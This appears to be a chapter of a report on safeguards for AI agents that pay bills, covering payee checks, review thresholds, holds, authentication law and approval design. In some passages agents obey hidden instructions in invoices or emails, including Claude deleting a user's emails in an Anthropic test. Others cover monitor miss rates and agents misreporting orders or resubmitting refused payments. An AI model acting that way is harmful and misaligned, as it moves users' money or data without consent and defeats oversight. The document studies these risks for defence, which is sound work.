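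The UK scam figures cover only the four types of authorised push payment (APP) scam that a name check might stop, such as invoice fraud and impersonation of bank staff. These types made up around half of APP scam losses in 2021. The regulator compared scam payments sent to banks with the check against those sent to firms without it, using data from the third quarter of 2020 onwards.

This comparison can overstate the check's effect, because fraudsters may move to banks that don't use it. Suppose each group of banks receives 100 scams, and fraudsters then switch ten of them to the banks without the check. The banks with the check now receive 90 scams, 18% fewer than the other group's 110, but there are still 200 victims. The regulator found signs of such a move. In 2022, firms without the check handled less than 5% of Faster Payments by value but received 15% to 20% of the money lost to the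 relevant scams.

The check might work better now that almost every UK bank takes part, because fraudsters have fewer banks without it to use. Later UK figures don't show whether it does. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that scam losses over Faster Payments fell by around 21% after banks had to start reimbursing victims in October 2024, but that evaluation wasn't designed to measure the effect of name matching.

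The evidence on mistakes is stronger. Someone who has mistyped an account number has good reason to heed a warning, and no fraudster is telling them to ignore it. However, the 35% figure covers only some misdirected payments, mainly those with a wrong account number or sort code, which made up about a quarter of the total in late 2020.

SurePay's figures are much higher, but the article doesn't explain how the company calculated them or what else changed after 2017. In 2022 another provider told the UK regulator that fraud and misdirected payments had both fallen by more than three quarters in a European country where nearly all banks ran checks. The regulator replied that the reductions in the UK might be smaller.

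It is too early to see an effect on fraud in the EU as a whole. The European fraud figures that Payment Expert (2026) discussed in February predate the compulsory check. The Latvian survey suggests that people find the check useful, but it doesn't distinguish scams from typing errors.

An agent could do better or worse than the people in these figures. UK customers often paid despite a "no match" because a fraudster had coached them to expect it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) gives the example of a fraudster claiming that a "safe" account is too new to match. A fraudster can't persuade a policy engine this way, but the engine would also block payments to every honest supplier whose name doesn't match. If the owner can override the block, the fraudster will coach the owner.

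### Sanctions and fraud records

Sanctions lists name people and organisations that firms may not pay. Banks compare payees with these lists, usually allowing for different spellings, so an innocent payee with a common name can trigger an alert. The engine should screen the name on the account when the bank provides it, because a sanctioned payee can put a different name on the invoice the agent reads.

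The studio depends almost entirely on banks for fraud records. It can't see that three other firms reported the same account as fraudulent last week, but a bank may be able to. The engine should accept the result of a fraud check only from the bank or screening company. It should also repeat the check for suppliers on the allowlist, since a criminal can later gain control of a legitimate account.

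If a bank rejects a payee, the refusal has to apply to every payment method. Otherwise the agent may try to pay the same payee by card, and then from a stablecoin wallet.

### Changed bank details

Suppose the printer's invoice arrives as usual, for the right job and amount, but with a new account number. A fraudster has got into the printer's email and replaced that one line of the PDF. The invoice contains no hidden instructions.

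Defences against prompt injection may miss a forged bill if it contains no instructions for the AI. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that traces where the details of an agent's action came from. In one of its examples, the system should allow an agent to pay an electricity bill to the account number in the bill file, because the user requested the payment, the file contains no instructions for the AI and the payment matches the bill. This is the right decision for a genuine bill, but a forged one could pass the same tests, so the system would probably allow that payment too.

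The engine needs to separately compare the payee's account number with the one the owner last verified. If the numbers differ, the supplier counts as new, however long the studio has known them, and goes through the phone call and waiting period again. This should happen whether the agent describes the change as a correction, a second account or a new supplier with a similar name.

When a supplier's payment details change, the owner has to confirm the change by calling a number that was on file before it. Replying to the email about the change or calling the number on the new invoice may reach a fraudster. The agent shouldn't do the confirming, because it would probably take the contact details from the same inbox. With nine suppliers, these calls should be rare enough for the owner to make all of them.

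If the bill must be paid right away, paying the old account is usually safer than paying the new one. The real printer probably still owns the old account, and if they have closed it, the bank will normally return the money.

### Payments that pass every check

The swapped account number should fail the allowlist check and the engine's comparison with the stored number. In the euro area it should also fail the name check, if the engine sends the printer's name from its own records. A careful fraudster will try to change that name too, for example by writing that "Halden Services" now collects the printer's bills. If the owner adds Halden without calling the printer, the fraudster's account will be on the allowlist under its correct name, and the agent will pay it every month.

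A matching name can help a fraudster. The Payment Systems Regulator found cases in which fraudsters sent victims to mule accounts that produced a match, to convince the victims that the payment was genuine. A fraudster might also register a company with almost the same name as the supplier. The bank then correctly confirms the account holder's name, and only the phone call to the real supplier is likely to expose the fraud.

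Some payees on the allowlist pass money on to others. If the studio allows payments to an online marketplace or a payment processor, its agent can in effect pay anyone who sells through that company. The allowlist then needs to identify the seller too. If the order doesn't name the seller, the owner should confirm each purchase or set a low limit for the marketplace or processor.

Payee checks also don't help when the correct supplier bills for something by mistake or dishonestly. If the printer bills 480 dollars for brochures that nobody ordered, the account is on the list, its name matches, its record is clean and its number hasn't changed. The studio can catch this only by comparing the bill with a purchase order or having someone who knows what it ordered review the payment.

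## Deciding which payments a person must see

Someone who knows what the studio ordered has to review some of its payments, but the agent saves little work if the owner reviews them all. The studio therefore sets an escalation threshold, the amount or risk level above which the policy engine sends a payment to a person for review. The owner picked 500 dollars more or less by feel, but it would be better to compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

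### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when

q × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the payment is harmful, L is the money the account holder would permanently lose, q is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful payment, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay.

Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, the account holder recovers 20% of a loss, and a review costs 2 dollars. These figures and the variations below are illustrative. A harmful payment of 5,000 dollars would cost the account holder 4,000 dollars after recovery. The expected loss per payment is 0.1% of that, or 4 dollars, and review prevents half of it, or 2 dollars. That equals the cost of the review, so the threshold for review is 5,000 dollars.

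If r is the share of a loss that the account holder can recover, the threshold is c ÷ (q × p × (1 − r)). Changing the inputs moves it a long way:

| Illustrative case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| p 0.1%, q 50%, 20% recoverable, c 2 dollars | 5,000 dollars |
| New payee, so p is 1% | 500 dollars |
| Tired reviewer, so q is 10% | 25,000 dollars |
| New payee and tired reviewer | 2,500 dollars |
| Instant payment, nothing recoverable | 4,000 dollars |
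| Card payment, 70% recoverable | About 13,300 dollars |
| Urgent bill, so a review costs 10 dollars | 25,000 dollars |

A single threshold for all payments is therefore crude. Reviewing the printer's $480 bill prevents an expected loss of 19 cents if the studio has paid the same account for years. If the account is new, the review prevents an expected loss of $1.92, which is almost as much as the review costs.

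On these numbers the owner would never need to see a listed supplier's bill, because the studio's hard limit of 2,000 dollars is well below 5,000. Keeping the 500-dollar threshold is still reasonable, because if one bill a month exceeds it, the reviews cost 24 dollars a year. The formula also compares averages, which suits a bank with millions of payments better than a studio that could miss its rent after one bad payment.

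### What the formula leaves out

An attacker who knows the threshold will stay below it. If payments of 5,000 dollars go to a person, the attacker will forge an invoice for 4,900, and p will be higher just under the threshold than anywhere else. One remedy is to review some smaller payments at random. If the engine sends one in 20 to a reviewer who catches half of the harmful ones, a fraudster who takes ten payments has about a 22% chance of having at least one stopped. Random review does little against a fraudster who needs only one payment, and it costs an average of 10 cents per payment.

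The value of q also depends on what has gone wrong. A reviewer may easily notice a bill for 4,800 dollars that should have been 480. If a fraudster has deceived the owner, q is close to zero when the owner reviews the payment, so no threshold makes that review worthwhile. A colleague who hasn't spoken to the fraudster is more likely to catch the fraud.

Reviewers also get tired, so q can fall as the threshold comes down. Suppose a firm lowers its threshold from 5,000 dollars to 500 and its reviewer now sees 400 payments a month instead of 20. If q drops from 50% to 10% as a result, the firm catches more of the small harmful payments but misses most of the large ones it used to stop. (How much attention people really pay to such requests is the subject of the next section.)

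Reviewers also sometimes refuse good payments. If they wrongly refuse one in 100, and each mistake costs 50 dollars in late fees and apologies, that adds an average of 50 cents to the cost of each review. This raises the base-case threshold from 5,000 to 6,250 dollars.

### Why most alerts are false

A bank can use a filter, software that flags payments with signs of fraud or error, instead of relying on the amount. Harmful payments are so rare that even a good filter mostly flags harmless ones, which is called the base-rate problem.

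Suppose an agent platform handles 10,000 payments, 10 of them harmful, and its filter catches 8 of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990. Reviewers would get about 208 alerts, about 200 of them false. Fewer than 4% of the alerts would be real, so a reviewer who approved every flagged payment without looking would be right about 96% of the time.

The filter is still useful. Reviewing all 10,000 payments at 2 dollars each would cost 20,000 dollars, while reviewing only the 208 alerts costs 416. The filter also changes the thresholds. Among the flagged payments, p is about 3.8%, so a review is worth its cost for payments above roughly 130 dollars. Only two of the other 9,792 payments are harmful, so their threshold is about 24,500 dollars. A platform with such a filter should therefore send even fairly small flagged payments to a person and let nearly all the others through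 without review.

Alerts prevent harm only when reviewers catch the harmful payments among them. If the filter flags 8 of 10 harmful payments and reviewers catch half of those, the platform stops 4 of the 10. A more sensitive filter won't help much if it doubles the queue and reviewers start to skim.

A small firm can hardly learn any of this from experience. The studio pays about 144 bills a year, so if one payment in 1,000 is harmful, it would see one roughly every seven years. The filter would raise about 20 false alerts in that time, and by then the owner will probably have stopped taking alerts seriously. This is a reason to let the bank tune the filter, since it handles far more payments.

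Fraud filters may be less accurate when agents make the payments. Banks built their fraud models around the habits of human customers. Participants at a June 2026 meeting, summarised in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), expected those models to flag legitimate agents just for being automated, and knew of no satisfactory solution. If the filter above wrongly flagged 20% of agents' payments instead of 2%, reviewers would get about 2,000 alerts, and only one in 250 would be real. Nobody appears to have published the actual rate. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* suggests giving each agent its own account or wallet, so that the bank can learn what is normal for that agent. That should help much more with an agent that pays the same suppliers every month than with one that shops around.

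### Europe's exemptions from strong customer authentication

EU law already sets thresholds above which a payer has to get involved in ordinary payments. The required step, strong customer authentication, checks the payer's identity rather than whether the payment is sensible. It still makes the payer stop, and for online payments the payer's bank has to make them aware of the amount and the payee.

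The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), last amended in 2023. Banks and other payment providers may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros if the payer's earlier remote payments since the last authentication either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. Because only earlier payments count, a provider using the 100-euro test can let through four payments of 30 euros, 120 euros in all, before the fifth needs authentication.

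Which of these tests the provider uses can matter a great deal for an agent, though it hardly matters for a person shopping online. An agent making ten-cent payments, a common size for agents' purchases on blockchains, could make about a thousand of them before reaching 100 euros, but it would use up an allowance of five payments almost at once.

Providers may also skip authentication for larger payments that they judge low-risk, up to an amount that depends on their own fraud rate. The last two columns below show the expected fraud on a payment at each limit, calculated by multiplying the amount by the highest permitted fraud rate.

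| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, bank transfers | Expected fraud, cards | Expected fraud, transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% | 13 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% | 15 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent and unauthorised remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. A payment still counts as fraud if the provider later recovers the money. If the studio were in the EU and owed the printer 480 euros, its bank could use this exemption for the transfer only if the bank's fraud rate was no more than 5 cents per 1,000 euros. Above 500 euros, the exemption isn't available at any fraud rate.

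The table follows the same logic as the formula, since a provider with less fraud may set a higher threshold. But its amounts would be a poor guide for human review. With the earlier illustrative values for q and recovery, a check on a card payment with 15 cents of expected fraud prevents a loss of 6 cents on average. That may justify a fingerprint on a phone, which takes a second or two, but it doesn't justify a 2-dollar review. If a review costs 2 euros and p is 0.005%, the lowest rate in the table, the formula gives a review threshold of 100,000 euros. The right threshold for agents is probably much lower, because the fraud rate excludes honest mistakes such as paying a bill twice.

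As well as having a low fraud rate, the provider must check each payment in real time and find no abnormal spending, unusual device or software, malware, known fraud pattern, abnormal payer location or high-risk payee location. An agent that is working correctly could easily fail these checks, because it may connect from a data centre in another country and pay forty bills in a minute.

If the provider's fraud rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, it has to stop using the exemption for that range of amounts until the rate has been low enough for a full quarter. Banks could treat agents similarly, raising an agent's escalation threshold after a good record and lowering it automatically after a bad one. Judging an agent's record would take a lot of data. At a rate of 0.005%, a bank would expect about one bad payment in 20,000, so it would have to pool the records of many customers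 who use the same agent.

Some exemptions have no maximum amount. The payer can authenticate once to put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the bank may then skip authentication for payments to that payee. The payer can also authenticate once for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, which would cover the studio's rent but not the printer's varying bills. Any change to the list or the series needs authentication again. Transfers between a customer's own accounts are exempt only within one bank, so this exemption doesn't cover an agent moving savings to another bank for a better rate. Banks don't have to use these exemptions.

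### India's threshold for recurring payments

India sets a fixed threshold for extra authentication, whatever the provider's fraud rate. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since 21 April 2026, a customer can register a mandate for recurring payments by card, prepaid instrument or UPI. Registration and the first payment need an extra authentication step. Later payments need it only if they exceed 15,000 rupees, about 158 dollars.

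The threshold is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The framework doesn't explain the higher figure, but a plausible reason, based on the formula, is that these payees are regulated institutions, so a payment to one of them is less likely to be fraudulent and easier to trace.

The threshold applies to each payment. The relevant heading mentions a "velocity check", which normally limits how many payments go through in a period, but the text below it contains only the two amounts. A customer can set a maximum per payment for a mandate with varying amounts. However, payments under these mandates are exempt from any other limits the customer has set, so three mandate payments of 15,000 rupees could go through in one day on a card capped at 20,000 rupees a day. An owner who uses such mandates with an agent should set the limit in each mandate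 and keep the number of mandates small.

### Applying these rules to agents

Lawyers broadly agree that an agent's involvement doesn't remove the need for authentication in the EU or the UK, which kept the EU rules after Brexit. According to Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents*, the payer's bank must authenticate the payer when an agent starts a payment or sets up a mandate for a merchant to collect money, unless an exemption applies. But the usual authentication factors, such as a face scan or a passcode, are designed for a person who is present. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the requirements poorly suited to agents that make many payments for a consumer.

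Ashurst sees two ways around this: the list of trusted beneficiaries, and payments that the merchant initiates under a mandate. In both cases, the payer authenticates when choosing the payee or signing the mandate, and later payments go through without the payer's involvement. This satisfies the authentication rules, but the business still has to decide which bills its owner should look at.

In September 2026, the payment company GoCardless and the charity Trussell tested this approach with real money in the UK, letting donors set up a regular donation by chatting with an agent. GoCardless reports in *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) that the donor confirmed the Direct Debit mandate in a GoCardless checkout inside the chat, and the payments then ran like any other Direct Debit. GoCardless, which sells bank payment services, concludes that bank payments suit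 agents well, but it does not give error or fraud rates. An agent also has far less room for error with a fixed donation to one charity than with a studio's supplier bills.

UK regulators have so far left the choice of threshold to firms. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) covers firms that use agents and firms that receive payment orders from agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the regulator expects senior managers to ensure that escalation arrangements are appropriate for the risks, and firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all. A bank that escalates agents' payments above 5,000 pounds should therefore be able to explain that figure, for example by writing down its estimates of q, p, L and c.

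The underlying rules may change. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed in October 2026, asked for views on agentic payments. According to the law firm Linklaters, the questions cover consent, authentication and liability. The UK government also plans to remove authentication requirements from the detailed technical standards so that the FCA can write more flexible rules.

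Change in the EU will be slower. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled its vote on a new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December 2026. Most of the regulation would apply only 21 months after it enters into force, so the current exemptions will probably govern agents' payments until at least late 2028.

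Most financial firms may not yet need to decide which agent payments a person must see. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey, published in October 2026, had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

### Holding a payment instead of asking for approval

Instead of requiring approval, a rule can put a payment on hold so that someone has time to check or cancel it. If nobody objects, the payment goes through. The owner doesn't have to respond to every harmless bill, but a hold achieves nothing if the owner never sees the notice.

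A hold can be worth using on payments too small to justify a review. Suppose, again for illustration, that a hold costs 20 cents on average, because most bills aren't urgent, and leads someone to stop one harmful payment in five. With p at 0.1% and 20% recoverable, the hold pays for itself on payments above 1,250 dollars, compared with 5,000 for a review. If the agent sends each order a day before the bill is due, a 24-hour hold costs almost nothing.

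For recurring payments in India, the card issuer or other provider must generally notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment, giving the merchant's name, the amount, the time and the reason. The customer can authenticate and cancel that payment or the whole mandate. Automatic top-ups of road-toll and transit cards need no notice. Customers choose how they receive the notice. As with other bank alerts, an agent's owner should pick a channel that the agent can't read.

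Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let UK banks delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer and need time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. The delay can last until the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order, so a payment ordered on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes. Otherwise, the bank would normally have to complete the payment by the end of the next business day or refuse it.

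A UK bank can use the power only when it suspects dishonesty. It could hold the studio's payment if it suspected that an outsider had redirected the money with hidden text in an invoice. If the agent misreads 480 as 4,800, nobody has been dishonest, so the bank couldn't use the power even if the amount looked odd. The business needs its own rule for such errors.

Since October 2025, Singapore's major retail banks have held a digital transfer for 24 hours, or rejected it, if the account has at least 50,000 Singapore dollars and the transfer would bring the total sent within 24 hours to more than half of the balance. The banks add up the transfers, so splitting them doesn't avoid the hold. But the rule doesn't protect accounts with less than 50,000 dollars, and a thief who takes 40% of a larger balance each day won't trigger it. An agent that moves idle savings to a better account at another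 bank might well trigger it, even with its owner's full approval.

There is little evidence on how much fraud either measure prevents. UK scam losses fell after October 2024, but compulsory reimbursement began the same month as the holds, so it is unclear how much the holds contributed. Singapore's hold is newer, and no public comparison seems to separate its effect from that of the country's other anti-scam measures. It would help to know how many held payments turned out to be fraudulent, how many customers insisted on paying anyway, and how many legitimate payments were delayed.

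A new EU regulation may soon give banks a stronger reason to hold payments. Finologee's *PSR*, a software vendor's account of the negotiations, describes a provision under which the payer would not bear the loss if the bank had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud and failed to stop the payment. Banks would then probably hold more doubtful payments, and these could include many legitimate payments by agents, because agents pay in unusual patterns.

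A sensible arrangement for the studio would be to escalate any payment that goes to a new account or that the bank flags. For listed suppliers, the engine would hold bills between 500 and 2,000 dollars for one day and text the owner, and pay smaller bills immediately. If the owner can't read messages, the engine should treat the held bills as escalated and wait, because an unread notice gives no protection.

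## Designing a confirmation that works

When the engine escalates a payment, someone has to approve or refuse it. The Paypers reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. An approval protects the studio only if the person can spot what is wrong with the payment and the bank then sends exactly what they approved.

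### Who can notice which harm

The studio could ask its owner, a second employee or a reviewer at the bank to confirm a payment. Each knows different things about it. The entries below are judgements based on what each person can see, not measurements.

| What has gone wrong | Account holder | Second employee | Bank reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads 480 as 4,800 | Likely to notice | Likely, with the purchase order at hand | Only if the amount is unusual for the account |
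| Hidden text sends the money to a new account | Likely, if the screen shows that the account is new | Likely, on the same condition | Possibly, if others have reported the account |
| The agent buys something nobody asked for | Likely | Only if they know what the owner asked for | Unlikely |
| A fraudster has deceived the owner | Unlikely | Fairly likely, if they contact the supplier themselves | Possibly, from the bank's fraud data |

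The owner is usually the best person to judge whether a bill is right, because the owner ordered the work. A second employee is better at confirming a supplier's new bank details. That employee has to check with the supplier rather than the owner, because an owner who has been fooled will say the details are correct.

A second approver also needs the authority to approve the payment. Otherwise, an employee who may spend 200 dollars could approve an agent's order for 2,000. In Blackburn and colleagues' design for ChainIT, if the agent may not make a payment on its own, someone with independent authority over that payment has to approve it. The approval covers only that payment and does not change the agent's limits.

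### From the order to the approval

Suppose the printer's 480-dollar bill arrives with a new account number and the engine escalates it. A sound confirmation would work like this:

1. The engine locks the order. The agent can withdraw it but can no longer edit it.
2. The bank fills the confirmation screen from the locked order, with the payee, the full account number, the amount, the currency and the date.
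3. The screen gives the reason for the escalation as a fact the owner can check, such as "New account. The last six payments went to an account ending 2291."
4. The request appears in the bank's own app, on a phone that the agent can't operate.
5. The owner approves or refuses, and proves who they are with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
6. The bank ties the approval to the details on the screen.
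7. Just before sending the money, the bank compares the order with those details. If anything differs, it refuses the payment. An approval works only once.
8. If the owner hasn't answered by the deadline, the bank refuses the payment.

The second step matters because the agent may be wrong about its own payment order. An agent that has followed hidden instructions in an invoice may report "Paying the printer's March bill, as usual", and an agent that has misread the amount will repeat the wrong amount. The agent's explanation can still be useful, for instance by reminding the owner which job the bill is for. It should appear below the payment details, labelled as written by the agent.

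A separate phone matters because many agents work inside the owner's browser and can press an Approve button on any web page they can reach. If the confirmation appears in the agent's own chat window, the bank can't tell what the owner saw.

If a payment is refused when nobody answers, a genuine bill can go unpaid while the owner is on a plane. The studio can reduce that problem by naming a deputy and having the agent send payment orders a few days before they are due.

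The bank also has to limit repeat requests. In September 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor ignored the first requests but eventually accepted one. An agent that resubmits a refused payment every ten minutes would put similar pressure on the owner, even if it is only trying to finish its task. After a refusal, the engine should block the same payment until the owner reopens it.

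### Tying the approval to the details

EU law already requires part of this design. Article 5 of the authentication rules, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires "dynamic linking" when a payer authenticates a remote payment. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The resulting authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee, and any change to either voids it. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering. The FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* has near-identical wording for the UK.

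If the owner approves 480 euros and someone changes the order to 4,800, the code no longer matches and the bank has to reject the payment. The rule does not cover the invoice, the date or the reason for paying.

The rule is also looser for batches. If the studio approves several payments at once, the code has to match the total and the listed payees, but not the amount for each payee. Suppose the owner approves 480 for the printer and 1,200 for the paper merchant. An order with the two amounts swapped has the same total and payees, so it could still fit the code. A bank can also link the code to each amount, and it should do so when an agent has assembled the order.

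Two proposals from September 2026 tie the approval to more details. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) sets out a general method for deciding what an organisation must have in place before it deploys an agent. Its worked example is a fictional bank whose assistant explains a customer's electricity bill and helps pay it. The customer reviews the payment in the bank's own interface. A separate service then checks the approval and the bank's current rules before the money moves, and the agent has no credential that would let it bypass this service. If the approval control or the record-keeping fails, the bank makes no new payments.

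Cuneo and colleagues also describe tests the bank should run before release. In one, a tester changes the payee after the customer has approved the payment, and the system must reject it. In another, the connection fails after the payment has gone through, and the system must check what happened instead of paying again. They have run none of these tests because the bank doesn't exist, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated the method empirically.

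ChainIT's design uses a hash, a short code that software computes from the full text of the order. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different hash. The approver approves the hash, and the system that sends the payment computes it again from the actual bank instruction. If several people must approve, they all approve the same hash. A batch approval counts only if it is tied to each payment in the batch. Like AI-GRACE, the design has no published test results, and its authors sell the product.

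| Does the approval cover… | EU rule | AI-GRACE | ChainIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee and amount | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Currency | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Account | Not listed | Yes | Yes, source and destination |
| Date or period of validity | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose or invoice | No | Not listed | Yes, as a hash |

Including the invoice in the confirmation stops anyone from swapping the document after approval, which helps in a later dispute, but it doesn't prove that the invoice is genuine.

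A hash also protects only what the approver could see. If it covers the account number but the screen shows only "Printer, $480", the owner has formally approved a number they never saw. Blackburn and colleagues therefore want the screen to show the important fields, any warnings and the role in which the person is approving. Long account numbers are hard to compare by eye, so a note that the number is new will probably help more than the number itself.

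### Payment passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The secret key stays on the user's device or in their password manager, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device signs a challenge from the genuine site, and a copycat site can't use the signature. Using a passkey removes the shared password that would let an agent pass as its owner.

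Visa uses passkeys to approve card payments. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had made live purchases at independent merchants in Europe, including the travel site lastminute.com, with more than 30 card issuers taking part. The company said payment passkeys secured every purchase. This shows that banks can let agents make payments under the EU's authentication rules. Visa didn't publish the number of purchases or any figures on fraud, mistaken purchases or refused requests.

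It matters a lot when the shopper uses the passkey. According to Visa, each purchase is linked to the shopper's explicit instruction, and agents act within limits the shopper has set. If the shopper approves the finished basket, they can see whether the agent has picked the wrong shoes. If they approve an instruction such as "running shoes for up to 150 euros" and the agent shops later, the passkey proves that they set the limit. The announcement doesn't specify whether shoppers in the programme approved the basket or the instruction.

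### How reliably agents ask before paying

AI developers also train agents to ask before they do something consequential. OpenAI published an early measurement of this in its January 2025 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for Operator, a web-browsing agent. On 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. If the studio relied on an agent with that record to ask before paying each of its 144 bills a year, the agent would pay about 12 without asking.

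That estimate is rough. OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions, so the test is better evidence about online purchases and emails than about supplier bills, and later models may well ask more reliably. A high confirmation rate also isn't enough on its own, because an agent that asks before every click would score 100% but tire its owner with unnecessary requests.

Hidden text can also stop an agent from asking for confirmation. When Anthropic introduced a browser version of its model Claude in August 2025, it described a test in which a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. Before Anthropic added safeguards, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Across 123 attack tests, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. That November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model under a different test.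 These rates cover attacks of all kinds, most of which didn't involve payments.

Some developers now use a separate system to decide when an agent must ask for confirmation. Google's October 2025 documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model describes a safety service that assesses each proposed action and can require the user's confirmation. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of most approval requests. In Anthropic's own tests, this second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

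The second figure is based on about nine misses, and deleting the wrong files is different from paying the wrong supplier. Still, a policy engine that compares two amounts, such as 2,000 and 4,800, doesn't miss one case in six. An agent's own questions should therefore supplement the engine's escalations, never replace them. They are most useful where the engine has no rule, for example when an invoice includes a delivery charge that nobody mentioned.

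### How three people approved Citi's Revlon payment

More approvers don't guarantee a better check. In August 2020 Citibank, which handled a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them almost $894 million, most of it the bank's own money.

Citi required three people to handle such a payment. One contractor entered it, a second checked it, and a Citi manager approved it. For technical reasons, the loan software had to process the whole principal as if Revlon were repaying it. To send the principal to an internal account instead of the lenders, the staff had to fill in three override fields. They filled in only one, and all three people believed that was enough.

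The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning gave no amount, and the staff, who expected 7.8 million dollars to leave, continued. Citi discovered the error the next day.

If three reviewers each miss half of all errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in eight gets past all of them. At Citi the mistakes were closely related, because everyone misunderstood the software in the same way and looked at the same confusing screen, so a third approver added almost no protection. A line reading "894 million dollars will leave the bank" would probably have been more effective.

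This is a single case with neither an AI agent nor a fraudster, so it can't show how often approvers fail. But the same mechanism applies to agent payments, because an owner and a bookkeeper who both rely on the agent's summary will share its mistakes. For two independent checks, the owner could compare the bill with the order while the bookkeeper compares the account with the supplier's records.

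Citi had another failure in April 2024, which the Financial Times reported the following February. An employee meant to credit $280 to a customer's account but credited $81 trillion. The employee was using a backup system whose amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete by hand. A second employee checked the entry and missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances about 90 minutes after the credit was posted. Citi reversed the credit within hours, and no money left the bank.

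The third employee caught the error by seeing its effect on the balances, while the first two had looked at the entry. A studio can do the same by having someone compare the bank statement with the month's orders, although this check may come too late to recover an instant payment. Software is better than people at stopping an error this large, because a hard limit of almost any size would have blocked 81 trillion dollars without relying on a tired employee to notice the amount.

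### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. In its March 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and gave approval fatigue as a reason to show users fewer requests.

The 93% approval rate doesn't show whether people were paying attention, because it doesn't show how many of the bad requests they approved. If nearly all the requests were fine, careful users would approve nearly all of them too. With one harmful payment in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The figure also comes from coding requests, which arrive much faster than bills and often concern actions that the user can undo.

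Laboratory evidence suggests that rare problems are hard to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in pictures resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Spotting a wrong account number on a payment screen is a different task, so the percentages don't transfer. But harmful payments are much rarer than 1 in 100, so the effect could be at least as strong for them.

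Airports test baggage screeners by projecting fake images of weapons into luggage scans. A firm with many approvals could similarly test its reviewers by adding payments that never execute, such as a real supplier's bill with a changed account number. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20, the observed catch rate is 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 48% to 86%. Even this rough estimate would be more useful than a guess for setting an escalation threshold.

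A monthly test would be excessive for the studio. It can do more by setting thresholds that keep requests few and by making unusual requests look different. A request to pay a new account shouldn't have the same layout and green button as a request to pay a slightly large bill.

### Fraud rates with and without authentication

Europe has the best data on whether making the payer authenticate reduces fraud, though the data cover ordinary payments, presumably made mostly by people. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraud in 2024 at 4.2 billion euros, or about 2 euros in every 100,000 paid.

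Authentication appears to reduce card fraud. Within the European Economic Area (EEA), the fraud rate for card payments without strong customer authentication was twice the rate with it. Where the merchant's payment provider was outside the EEA, it was three times as high by value.

The reverse is true of bank transfers, and authenticated transfers have more fraud. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks exempting from authentication the kinds of transfer that fraudsters rarely target, such as those between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems.

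An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose transfers to new payees would lose 10 cents per 1,000 euros to fraud without authentication, but lose only 5 cents with it. Transfers between a customer's own accounts lose half a cent per 1,000 euros without authentication. The authenticated transfers then have ten times the fraud rate of the others, even though authentication has halved their fraud. The card payments with and without authentication also differ in other ways, so neither comparison measures how much fraud authentication prevents.

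The data also cover the two arrangements lawyers suggest for agents: trusted-payee lists and card payments that the merchant starts under a mandate.

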